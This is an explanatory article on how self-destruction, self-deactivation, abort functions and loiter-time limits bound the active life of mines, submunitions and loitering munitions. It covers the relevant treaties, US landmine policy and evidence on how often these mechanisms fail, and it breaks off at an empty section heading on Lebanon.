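# Self-deactivation, abort functions and loiter-time limits on autonomous munitions

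## What are self-deactivation, abort functions and loiter-time limits?

Self-deactivation, abort functions and loiter-time limits are ways to stop a weapon that can attack by itself after someone has released it. A mine self-deactivates when the battery it needs to fire runs flat. An abort function lets an operator call off a drone that is already diving, for example when a bus comes into the camera's view. A loiter-time limit restricts how long a drone can search, for example to two hours if that is all the fuel it carries. Self-deactivation and loiter-time limits restrict the weapon's *active life*, the period during which it can be triggered or can attack, whereas an abort stops one attack and may leave the weapon flying.

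*Autonomous munitions* are weapons that, once released, select or trigger on a target without a further human decision. Landmines are the most familiar kind. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, classes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off without human intervention. Some *submunitions*, the small munitions that a bomb, shell or rocket releases, carry sensors and work on the same principle. So do some *loitering munitions*, which are expendable armed aircraft that wait over an area for a target and then crash into it. In 1907, before most of these weapons existed, states agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them.

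### Why a released weapon needs a limit

With most weapons, a person chooses where and when the explosion happens. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons-policy group Article 36, contrasts such attacks with systems that apply force to a "what", or target profile. A target profile is a pattern of sensor readings, such as a weight, a heat shape or a radar signal. The system compares its readings with the profile for a period of time and strikes when they match. Whoever released it knows the profile and roughly the area, but not which object will match the profile or when.

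At the moment of release, that person did know what was on the road, who lived nearby and what the enemy was using, but those facts go out of date. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them, and trucks of the same shape may be full of families leaving town. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds. The munition keeps responding to the same profile even when the facts have changed.

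The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can judge the attack. On this view, the user must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that other lawyers date the start of an attack differently, but the practical difficulty is the same whoever is right. The chance that something relevant will change grows with the size of the area and the length of the operation, and it grows faster where people are moving about. A time limit restricts how old the human judgement behind a strike can be, but it does not improve the weapon's ability to tell a troop carrier from a bus.

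### What brings the danger to an end

In mines and submunitions, the limit is usually built into the weapon. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) provides the standard definitions. It is the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. *Self-destruction* means that an automatic mechanism destroys the munition, usually by detonating it after a set time or event. *Self-neutralization* means that a built-in mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it, for example by locking the firing pin. *Self-deactivation* means that the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted.

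The difference between self-destruction and self-deactivation matters when something breaks. To self-destruct, a mine needs a timer to run, a circuit to close and a detonator to fire. If any step fails, the mine may stay live. Self-deactivation doesn't depend on these steps, because a mine with an electrical fuze needs current to sense a target and to fire, and its battery eventually runs down. That makes self-deactivation a good back-up, but its timing is imprecise because temperature affects how long a battery lasts. It also doesn't work for a purely mechanical mine, in which the pressure of a foot releases a spring and no battery is needed.

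American policy requires landmines to have both self-destruction and self-deactivation. In a December 2025 memorandum, the Department of War (2025) calls mines without these features "persistent" and commits the US armed forces to using only non-persistent ones, which must self-destruct within 30 days of being laid.

Fuel also limits how long a munition in the air remains a threat. The journalist Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, describes a loitering munition as a kind of airborne mine that lasts only as long as its flight. Flight times vary widely. The HARM, a missile that homes on air-defence radars, has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation. The Harpy, a loitering munition for the same targets, can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles, so it has about 33 times as long to encounter the wrong radar. The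 Harop can stay up for as long as six hours, and the small Switchblade for about 15 minutes.

A *loiter-time limit* is any cap on how long this search can last, whether it comes from the fuel supply, the battery or a software setting shorter than the fuel would allow. Some loitering munitions can land, refuel and fly again, so fuel limits the length of each flight but not the weapon's total time in use. Running out of fuel also ends the search without disposing of the warhead, which comes down with the airframe unless the weapon is designed to do something else.

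Timers and fuel tanks run down regardless of what happens in the target area, so only a human command can stop an attack because an ambulance has just driven in. An *abort*, or wave-off, is a command that stops an attack already under way. A *recall* brings a launched munition back for recovery or sends it somewhere safe. Mines can have an equivalent. The Department of War memorandum allows the services to buy area-denial systems that soldiers switch on remotely when a threat is near and off when it has passed. Crews of the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles can already cancel or suspend an engagement.

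Every such command depends on a person who is watching, a working radio link and enough time to act. If contact fails, the munition follows its *lost-link behaviour*, the response its makers or users programmed for that case. It might fly home, keep circling or carry on with the attack. The ICRC holds that a weapon which gives its user no means of intervening must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. This is close to the 1996 protocol's wording on anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance.

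Users of existing systems also commonly restrict what a weapon may attack, where, and how many times. The ICRC (2016) listed limits on the task, targets (mostly objects and vehicles), area and time frame, along with procedures for a person to switch the weapon off. Ten years later, the ICRC wants a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. The treaty would also limit the scale of each operation.

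The way to cap the number of attacks depends on the weapon. A mine or a loitering munition explodes once, so the number released is the maximum number of attacks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions applies this idea by exempting certain sensor-guided weapons from its ban only if each contains fewer than ten submunitions. A gun can fire repeatedly, so its software or magazine has to limit the number of shots. These caps don't switch a weapon off at a set time, but they limit the harm one bad release can do.

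### Inoperable, inert and removed

A munition that has deactivated still contains its explosive, so it is not inert. IMAS's *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2019), part of the United Nations' mine-action standards, defines an *inert* munition as one with no explosive or other hazardous filling. A mine with a flat battery is inoperable, which is a weaker condition. Self-neutralization, in the same glossary, leaves a mine "not necessarily safe to handle", and in landmines the process may be reversible.

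Some mines also carry an anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine. If the device still worked after the main fuze had stopped working, a mine thought to be inactive might kill the person clearing it. The *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* therefore forbids the use of self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device built to keep working after the mine has deactivated.

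*Removed* means that somebody has found the object and taken it away or blown it up. No timer or battery can do that for a mine that failed to destroy itself, and a deminer cannot tell from the outside whether a mine is dead or its mechanism merely failed. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) accepts that a self-destructing mine may be safer than an ordinary one, but says that clearing the ground takes just as long and costs as much, perhaps more. The same objection came up twenty years later, when the United States decided to supply Ukraine with non-persistent mines. In an AFP interview quoted in The Moscow Times' *US Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024), Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said that self-deactivation was "not enough" and that deminers have to approach any explosive object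 knowing that it may explode.

The Department of War disagrees, arguing that mines that reliably self-destruct and self-deactivate pose no long-term hazard and so deal appropriately with the humanitarian risk. This argument depends heavily on the mines' reliability. The ICRC's *Measured in decades*, an article for the mine-awareness day of April 2026, warns that weather, shifting soil and damage can keep such mines active for longer than their makers intended.

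But the two sides would still disagree if every mechanism worked. The American argument concerns the years after a war, but the ICRC also objects to anti-personnel mines that are working as designed, because they explode under whoever steps on them. While it is active, a thirty-day mine is as dangerous to a child as one that will last for decades.

### Provoked and misdirected engagements

An autonomous munition can hit the wrong target in two different ways, and a limit that helps prevent one may do little to prevent the other.

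A *provoked engagement* is an attack that someone deliberately causes by giving the weapon, or the people who launch it, a false or staged trigger. Suppose that country A, in a tense week, keeps radar-hunting munitions circling near its border with country B. A militia that wants the two countries at war puts a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar on the roof of B's customs post. A munition detects the signal, matches it to the target profile and dives, without any malfunction.

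A *misdirected engagement* is an attack on the wrong object that results from error, malfunction or interference and that nobody meant to cause. Suppose A's munitions instead use cameras to look for armoured vehicles. At harvest time, in low light and dusty air, the software classifies a combine harvester as a troop carrier, and the munition hits it.

The same technique can cause either a misdirected or a provoked engagement, depending on intention, and the two may look identical from the ground. Atherton cites a United Nations research report on the danger of false data, and notes that an adversary could use such data to make a loitering munition crash away from its target or even return to its launch point. If troops feed it false data only to protect themselves and unwittingly send it into a village, the engagement is misdirected, but if they meant it to hit the village, the engagement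 is provoked.

The limits affect the two cases differently because of timing. A classification error depends on when the harvester happens to drive past, so a shorter search gives it fewer chances to occur. But if the militia knows when the munitions are overhead, it can switch on the transmitter while they still have plenty of fuel, and it may be able to pick a moment when A's operators are out of contact.

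The militia in the first case aims for *catalytic escalation*, in which a third party's act starts or worsens a conflict between two others. The idea goes back to a Cold War fear, recounted in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, that a small nuclear power would provoke a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union and, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction, come through untouched. This never happened, but Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made it more plausible.

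### Working, and working in time

Any of these limits has to work when someone needs it, and work soon enough. These two conditions are easy to confuse because published requirements for mines mostly concern the first. They specify the percentage of mines that must self-destruct or the number of days within which they must do so, and a mine that meets a thirty-day requirement can still kill someone on the second day.

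At the customs post, an abort works only if an operator is watching, the link is working and the command arrives before the munition hits. A 2.5-hour fuel limit is about as reliable as a limit can be, because the munition can't keep flying without fuel. But it would not have saved the customs post if the militia had switched on its transmitter in the first twenty minutes.

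## What must mines and submunitions do under the law when their time is up?

The legal requirements depend on the type of weapon. A scattered anti-personnel mine must normally destroy itself within 30 days, while an anti-vehicle mine buried by hand may stay live for as long as its parts last. More than 150 states have banned anti-personnel mines altogether, including those with self-destruct timers.

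### Harmless within an hour

The oldest of these rules is in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers mines at sea. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them, and mines that came adrift kept sinking merchant ships after the war. The states that met at The Hague thought it impossible to forbid such mines, so they agreed to restrict them.

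Article 1 of the convention, in the U.S. State Department's published text, allows unanchored mines only if they are built to become harmless "one hour at most" after whoever laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes when they have missed their target.

Only the rule on unanchored mines sets a time limit. The other two take effect when a moored mine's cable breaks or a torpedo misses its target. The convention is less strict about moored mines that stay in place. Under article 3, the warring states need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time", which the convention doesn't specify, and warn shipping when nobody is watching the minefield any longer.

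The torpedo rule is the closest old parallel to a limit on a loitering munition that finds no target. Both weapons travel and can remain dangerous after a failed attack. But later landmine treaties do not extend this rule to airborne weapons, because they define a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground.

Hague Convention VIII was also weaker than its one-hour rule suggests. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention binds states in a war only if all of them are parties to it. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. It does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states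 whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### From a choice to a requirement

By the 1970s armies could scatter mines from aircraft and artillery, often far from their own troops. They could not map mines dropped from aircraft as precisely as mines that soldiers planted in rows. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1980), the original mines protocol of the CCW, therefore let armies use remotely delivered mines in an area containing military objectives if they could accurately record where the mines were, or if every mine had an "effective neutralizing mechanism".

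The mechanism could be automatic, making the mine harmless or blowing it up when its user expected it to have served its military purpose, or it could be a remote control that a soldier would use to disable the mine later. The protocol did not specify a number of days or an acceptable failure rate. An army that kept good records did not need a mechanism, and hand-laid mines had no time limit.

In the 1990s, a growing number of landmine victims led states to revise the protocol. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, dates the revised version to 3 May 1996 and its entry into force to 3 December 1998. The revision covers civil wars as well as wars between states. It also replaced the old choice with two requirements for scattered anti-personnel mines: the user must record them, and they must have both self-destruction and self-deactivation. Remote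 control no longer satisfies the rule, since the 1996 definitions cover only mechanisms that work automatically. A mine that needs a signal to shut down stays live if its owner has retreated or lost the transmitter.

The requirements in the *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* depend on what the mine is for and how it reaches the ground:

| Type of mine | How it is laid | Required limit | Permitted failures |
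|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel | Remotely | Self-destruction and back-up self-deactivation | 10% after 30 days; 1 in 1,000 after 120 days |
| Anti-personnel | By hand, outside a marked area | The same | The same |
| Anti-personnel | By hand, inside a fenced, marked and monitored area | None | None set |
| Anti-vehicle | Remotely | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, with back-up self-deactivation, "to the extent feasible" | None set |
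| Anti-vehicle | By hand | None | None set |

Article 5 lets an army use a fence instead of a timer. The army may lay anti-personnel mines that last for decades if it marks the perimeter, keeps civilians out, and either clears the mines before it leaves or hands the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Mines that a launcher on the ground throws less than 500 metres count as hand-laid for this purpose, so the exception also covers mines laid at that range by a truck-mounted dispenser. Mines that throw their fragments forward in an arc of less than 90 degrees may go without a fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them is right beside them and soldiers monitor the area.

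States disagree about how strict some of these duties are. In the declarations attached to *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, Russia says a state border marked on the ground can count as part of the marking around a mined area when armed intruders repeatedly try to cross it.

A working timer does not end the user's responsibility. Article 10 requires the parties to clear, remove, destroy or maintain all minefields "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities", and it makes no exception for mines that should already have destroyed themselves. South Korea has declared that active hostilities will have ceased only when a peace regime replaces the armistice on the Korean peninsula. On that reading, the duty to clear has not yet begun there, more than seventy years after the fighting stopped.

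### The figures for 10,000 mines

Paragraph 3 of the protocol's Technical Annex sets the limits. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that the two mechanisms together leave no more than one in a thousand activated mines able to function as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose that an army scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines on one day, and that nobody steps on or clears any of them. By day 30 at least 9,000 must have destroyed themselves, so up to 1,000 may remain. By day 120 no more than 10 may still work. If none of the 1,000 explodes late, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, which means that it may fail in 1% of cases:

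10% × 1% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

When more mines self-destruct, fewer depend on the battery running down to disable them. If only 1% of the 10,000 mines failed to self-destruct, 100 would remain, and the back-up could fail in 10% of those without exceeding the limit. The annex still requires a back-up in every mine, however reliable the self-destruction mechanism is.

The annex does not require the number of live mines to fall further between day 30 and day 120. A minefield could therefore meet both requirements with 10,000 live mines on day 29, 1,000 on day 31, and 10 only when the deadline for the back-up arrived on day 120.

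The permitted 1% is the failure rate of the back-up *among mines that have already failed to self-destruct*. A manufacturer who tests batteries on a random sample of mines measures the failure rate among all mines instead. The two rates are equal only if the failures are independent, meaning that the battery is just as likely to run down on time in a mine whose self-destruction mechanism has failed as in any other mine.

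Suppose the back-up fails in 1% of all the mines, or 100 out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, about 10 of those 100 will also have failed to self-destruct, and the minefield just meets the standard. But one cause, such as a batch of faulty circuit boards, might both stop the timer and keep the battery from draining. If every back-up failure came from that cause, all 100 mines would still be live on day 120, ten times the permitted number. A shared cause can also help, because a battery that dies early prevents the mine from firing at a person as well as from destroying itself.

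The annex sets a limit for the two mechanisms combined, so the limit itself doesn't assume that they fail independently. That assumption is made when someone tests the mechanisms separately and multiplies their failure rates. Testing complete mines would avoid it, but a manufacturer would have to leave about 3,000 of them for 120 days and find none still working to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. The annex prescribes neither a test nor a level of confidence. It requires only that the mines be "designed and constructed" to meet the figures, so worse results in an actual minefield would not necessarily show that the design broke the rule.

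American officials estimate that their own mines fail far less often than the law allows. The Washington Times (2020) reported their figure as a 6 in 1 million chance that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period. That is an average of 0.06 live mines in every 10,000. Confirming this directly, at the same level of confidence, would require testing about 500,000 mines without a single failure, so the officials probably calculated the figure by multiplying separate failure rates.

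### Nine years to comply

States with large stocks of older mines obtained a way to postpone these requirements. When joining, a state could declare that it would defer compliance for mines made before the protocol entered into force, for up to nine years from that date. Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine declared that they would defer the self-destruction and self-deactivation requirements, although Belarus did so only for mines that are not remotely delivered. Hungary announced that it would not use the deferral and would destroy its entire stockpile by the end of 2000.

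During the deferral, scattered anti-personnel mines still had to meet either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation requirement, and other anti-personnel mines had to meet at least the self-deactivation requirement. The state also had to use non-compliant mines as little as feasible.

The annex counts the nine years from the date the protocol itself entered into force, so they ended on 3 December 2007. Even if each state could count from the date the protocol began to bind it, the last of the five periods, Russia's, would have ended in September 2014. None of these states can now rely on the deferral to justify laying old mines without the required mechanisms.

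### Anti-vehicle mines and the failed talks

Article 6(3) requires remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines to have an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible". It sets no percentages or fixed number of days. Elsewhere the protocol describes feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. An army can therefore argue that cost, old stocks or military need made the mechanism impracticable.

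The required lifetime is equally vague. The mine should stop working when it no longer serves the military purpose for which the army placed it, so a commander could justify a lifetime of a week to block a road or a year to block a valley.

From 2002 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva tried to write firmer rules for these weapons, which the CCW calls "mines other than anti-personnel mines". Denmark, the United States and other states submitted a draft protocol. But the *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006) records that after four years of work the group had not settled whether ordinary detectors must be able to find the mines or how long the mines may remain active. In the coordinator's compromise text, the article on active life had only a heading.

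An appendix set out three ways to fill the gap. The first, which many delegations wanted, was binding rules. Scattered anti-vehicle mines would always need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up, while hand-laid ones would need both only outside a marked perimeter. The second, proposed by one delegation, was an annex that each state could accept or refuse. It kept the 1996 limit of 1 in 1,000 mines still working after 120 days but allowed 45 days for self-destruction instead of 30. The third was to list the limits as voluntary good practice.

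The states that opposed binding limits argued that they would lose essential defensive capabilities for marginal humanitarian gains, since anti-vehicle mines did little harm to civilians. A country that expects tanks to cross a long border would have to keep re-laying a barrier that disappears after six weeks. Supporters of binding limits feared that a voluntary list would leave the most dangerous mines in use. The optional annex would have given each side part of what it wanted, but some delegations disliked adding optional rules to an already optional protocol, with different duties for different parties.

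Other disputes made a compromise harder. Some states wanted to prohibit exports of long-lasting mines that detectors can't find. Others questioned why they should not trade a weapon that the draft still allowed them to use behind a fence. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority could not outvote the states that objected, and the November 2006 review conference ended without a new protocol.

Nine years later the rules were still the same. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015) records that no specific international action had followed. At the meeting, which the centre hosted with two United Nations bodies, Louis Maresca of the ICRC said that article 6(3) remained the only rule in the protocol specific to anti-vehicle mines, and that nothing limited the lifespan of those laid by hand.

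The same meeting heard evidence against the claim that the mines did little harm. Rachel Irwin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported 137 incidents in the first nine months of 2015 that killed 232 people and injured 259. Civilians made up 54% of the casualties. In Cambodia, anti-vehicle mines caused more than 57% of landmine casualties from 2010 to 2014. The Khmer Rouge had laid them on roads and forest routes that went largely unused for years, until farmers arrived with ploughs and harvesting machines.

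A lifespan limit could have prevented the Cambodian cases if the Khmer Rouge had bought mines with one. It is harder to tell how many of the casualties in Irwin's count a 120-day limit would have prevented, because researchers often could not identify the type of mine after an explosion, let alone establish when it was laid.

### Why one ban rejects the distinction and another uses it

The 1996 protocol disappointed the governments that had wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. According to UNODA, the failure to reach consensus on a ban led to the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

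The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", regardless of how long it stays active. It therefore bans mines that destroy themselves after four hours as well as those that can kill for fifty years.

Supporters of the ban had a political reason to refuse an exception for self-destructing mines, besides the danger of active mines and the cost of clearance. Mostly rich armies owned self-destructing mines, so an exception would have let the United States keep its own while poorer states gave up the only mines they could afford. At the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997, the United States tried to keep the self-destructing anti-personnel mines it packed with anti-tank mines, and the other delegations refused.

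This choice makes the ban simple to apply, since nobody needs to test a timer or prove a failure rate. It also means the treaty makes no exception for mines with a shorter active life. A government that thinks it needs anti-personnel mines to defend itself has to leave the treaty, even if mines that stay active for two days would be enough.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treats the same mechanisms differently. Under article 2(2)(c), a weapon is not a cluster munition, and so falls outside the ban, if it meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage "a single target object", and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

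A weapon has to meet all five conditions. A container with hundreds of small bomblets is illegal even if every bomblet has a perfect self-destruct fuze, because it still fails the number, weight and sensor conditions. The convention sets no maximum failure rate for the self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. Its negotiators relied instead on limiting each weapon to nine submunitions. If all nine failed, they would leave nine dangerous objects behind, compared with dozens or hundreds from a traditional cluster bomb.

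The two treaties are easier to reconcile if we consider when each weapon does harm. An anti-personnel mine that works perfectly can kill a civilian on any day of its active life, whereas a sensor-guided submunition searches for a vehicle as it falls, usually for seconds, and then strikes or fails. The cluster munitions convention aimed to reduce the danger from submunitions that fail, which self-destruction and self-deactivation address, and the danger from explosions spread over a wide area, which the limits on number and targeting address. However, none of the five conditions requires the sensor to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one, or a real target from a decoy.

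### American policy since 2014

The United States has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty and has changed its own policy several times, mainly on where its forces may use anti-personnel mines. Under President Obama, they could use them only on the Korean peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. Under President Trump, the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) removed the geographic limit but kept the ban on "persistent" mines. President Biden restored the Korean restriction in 2022.

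In late 2024 Biden made an exception for Ukraine and agreed to supply it with landmines. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) describes the decision as a change to the administration's policy against such transfers. American officials argued that the mines would help slow Russian advances. Although the mines were non-persistent, Ukraine still had the same obligations as a party to the Mine Ban Treaty.

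The December 2025 memorandum from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) abolished the Korean restriction again. Regional military commanders may authorise non-persistent mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, and notify the Secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. The memorandum also ordered a review to recommend a lasting policy within 90 days. The interim rules were to remain in force until the Secretary signed a new policy. *Understanding Landmines*, a page from the American Quaker lobbying group FCNL, treats the memorandum as current policy.

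The American rules limit a mine's active life more strictly than the 1996 protocol does. The 30-day limit covers every mine, including anti-vehicle mines and those laid by hand, even if the mined area is fenced. The United States has thus imposed on itself a tighter version of the limit that negotiators could not agree on in 2006. The 2020 policy also provided for some mines that would self-destruct after two or 48 hours, an example that the 2025 text omits.

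The 2025 policy is looser about old stocks. In 2020 the department committed to keep dismantling any persistent mines left in its inactive stockpiles, but it will now dismantle only mines that are inoperable or unsafe. It can store any persistent mines in good condition, although the policy forbids their use in combat. A later secretary could lift that ban with another memorandum, whereas a state that has accepted a treaty limit would have to withdraw from the treaty or break it.

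New delivery systems make the permitted failure rates matter more. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can cover 32 acres with up to 960 mines. If a full load only just met the 1996 annex's standard for anti-personnel mines, as many as 96 mines (three per acre) could remain after 30 days, and about one after 120 days.

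### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and joined the treaty when an invasion seemed much less likely.

Ukraine has instead declared the Mine Ban Treaty "suspended" for the duration of the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts dispute that it can. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let countries withdraw during an armed conflict. If the critics are right, all anti-personnel mines remain illegal for Ukraine, including the self-deactivating ones it received from the United States.

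The five states that withdrew are now in a different legal position from Ukraine's, but they still face limits. The Dutch government's list of parties to *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* includes all five and shows no renunciation. None of them asked for the nine-year deferral, so any anti-personnel mines they scatter from aircraft or artillery must meet the 30-day and 120-day standards. Finland has also declared that it will observe the protocol in peacetime wherever it can apply, which matters because Finland might prepare its border before a war.

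However, the protocol does not require any of them to buy self-destructing mines for a prepared border defence. They may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that have no time limit if they fence, mark and monitor the area. That protection is weakest in the war these countries are preparing for, because under article 5(3) an army that loses the ground to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear the minefield while it can't get back to it. The attacker then has to maintain the fences and warnings, but only "to the maximum extent feasible", and the mines stay live even if it doesn't.

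## How often do self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms fail?

The US Defense Department's tests suggest that about one American scatterable mine in 10,000 fails to destroy itself, but a clearance company in Kuwait found far more failed mines than that rate could explain. The gap between test and field results is easier to measure for the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuze. About 1% of M85s failed to explode on a Norwegian test range, compared with about 10% at three sites in Lebanon. Field conditions and the choice of what to count as a failure each explain part of these gaps.

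### How a scatterable mine ends its life

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, reproduces the Army's description of how American scatterable mines arm. Each mine leaves its dispenser unarmed and needs two signals to arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell. The other is electronic and also sets the self-destruct time. After a short delay, which lets the mine come to rest and the crew get clear, its circuits run a self-test. About 0.5% of mines fail the test and explode at once.

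The rest stay active until something sets them off or their time runs out. Most systems offer a choice of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines explode at 80% to 100% of the chosen time, so mines set for 4 hours start to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to explode, its battery should go flat within 90 to 120 days of its release.

One weakness of this design is that the same electronic signal arms the mine and starts its self-destruct timer. A mine that does not receive the signal would lie on the ground unarmed, with no timer running to destroy it.

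### The fuze of the M85

A 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 M85s, each weighing 292 grams. The M85 has a mechanical fuze and no battery. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study published by Norwegian People's Aid, describes how the fuze works.

The shell opens about 500 metres above the ground, and its spin throws most of the bomblets outwards. The spin also pulls out a locking pin inside each fuze. A ribbon unfurls behind the bomblet, and the drag on it unscrews the striker, which frees a small slide to move into the armed position. As the slide moves, a pin lights a chemical delay designed to burn for 15 seconds. When the bomblet lands, the striker should hit the detonator. If the bomblet doesn't explode, the delay should fire the detonator, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

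The self-destruct device therefore gives the M85 a second way to fire the same detonator. It works only if the bomblet has armed, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can prevent arming. For example, the ribbon may tear off, or a neighbouring bomblet may dent the fuze on the way out of the shell. Either fault disables both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device, and the M85 has no battery that would run down afterwards and make the bomblet safer.

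### The American test record

The Defense Department's project office for mines told GAO that it had tested nearly 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and that none was still live after the tests. The office put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and of the battery back-up at more than 99.999%.

The tests are strong evidence about mines on a proving ground. With no live mines left out of 67,000, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of live mines under those conditions is below about 1 in 22,000, far better than the 1996 protocol requires. They are much weaker evidence about the back-up, because at a self-destruct failure rate of 1 in 10,000, only about seven of the mines would have relied on the battery to disable them.

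These rates are hard to reconcile with the later figure of 6 live mines in a million, given in the Department of Defense's January 2020 statement, *Landmine Policy*. Multiplying the rates gives less than one in a billion, and the statement doesn't explain how the 6-in-a-million figure was calculated. According to Task & Purpose's *The US military can officially sow the Earth with land mines again*, a Pentagon official applied that figure specifically to the Gator, a system that scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines from aircraft.

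Other military documents give much higher failure rates. According to the Army's 1998 field manual, which GAO quotes, 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. A July 2000 Army study found dud rates of over 7% for artillery-fired anti-tank mines with a short timer and over 10% for those with a long one.

A test of the Volcano system shows why figures for similar mines can differ so much. Of 564 mines, 66 failed in some way. One was a dud that could still explode, 24 were duds that had never armed, six exploded early and one exploded late. (GAO doesn't describe the other failures.) The failure rate is 0.2% counting only hazardous duds, 4.4% counting all duds, and 11.7% counting every failure. The official 99.99% is more plausible if it refers only to hazardous mines than if it covers everything left on the ground.

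### The duds around Al Jaber

The 1991 Gulf War was the largest combat test of these mines. The American services reported using 117,634 of them, all with timers of 15 days or less, and 116,770 of these were Gators. After the war, Kuwait's government hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber air base. CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed. GAO calculated that, at the official failure rate, about 12 should have remained from the whole war.

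In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense called the CMS data questionable and said the company had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. Its best example was the RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine. CMS reported 746 RAAM duds, but American forces had fired only 432.

GAO could not resolve that discrepancy but kept the CMS figures in its report. The department had offered no alternative data, and one of its own studies had used the CMS data to estimate the cost of clearing battlefields. The department's project manager for mines had visited the operation in 1992 and judged its records thorough and accurate. Kuwait paid CMS by the area it cleared, so the company did not earn more by reporting more duds.

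Even if we discard every artillery-fired mine as a possible mistake, 1,046 Gators remain, or 0.9% of all those used in the war, which is still about 90 times the official rate. The real rate was probably higher, because many Gators fell on suspected missile sites in Iraq, outside the sector that CMS cleared. For the anti-personnel Gators alone, the count is 841 out of 27,535, or 3.1%, which falls within the field manual's range.

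Some of the department's experts suggested to GAO that American forces might have dropped many thousands more mines than they recorded. The records were poor; according to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting them. But the United States had fewer than 700,000 Gator mines in its stockpile in 1990. If it had dropped them all, about 70 would have been duds at the official rate.

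The official rate could still be right if it excludes mines that never armed and if most of the 1,046 never did. CMS did not separate those mines from the rest and treated everything it found as hazardous. Its staff also told GAO that more than a year after the war they had seen what they thought were Gators explode for no visible reason, perhaps because of the desert heat. The batteries should have been dead for months by then, so if the staff identified the mines correctly, a mine can still explode after it loses the ability to sense a target.

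The evidence of actual harm is much weaker. The services attributed none of the 1,364 American casualties in the Gulf War to an American mine. GAO pointed out that the records did not firmly establish what caused the explosions behind 142 casualties, and the department replied that there was no evidence of American mines causing any of them. Both statements are true, but neither covers Kuwaiti or Iraqi civilians, because GAO did not study the effects on them.

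### Counting duds in Lebanon

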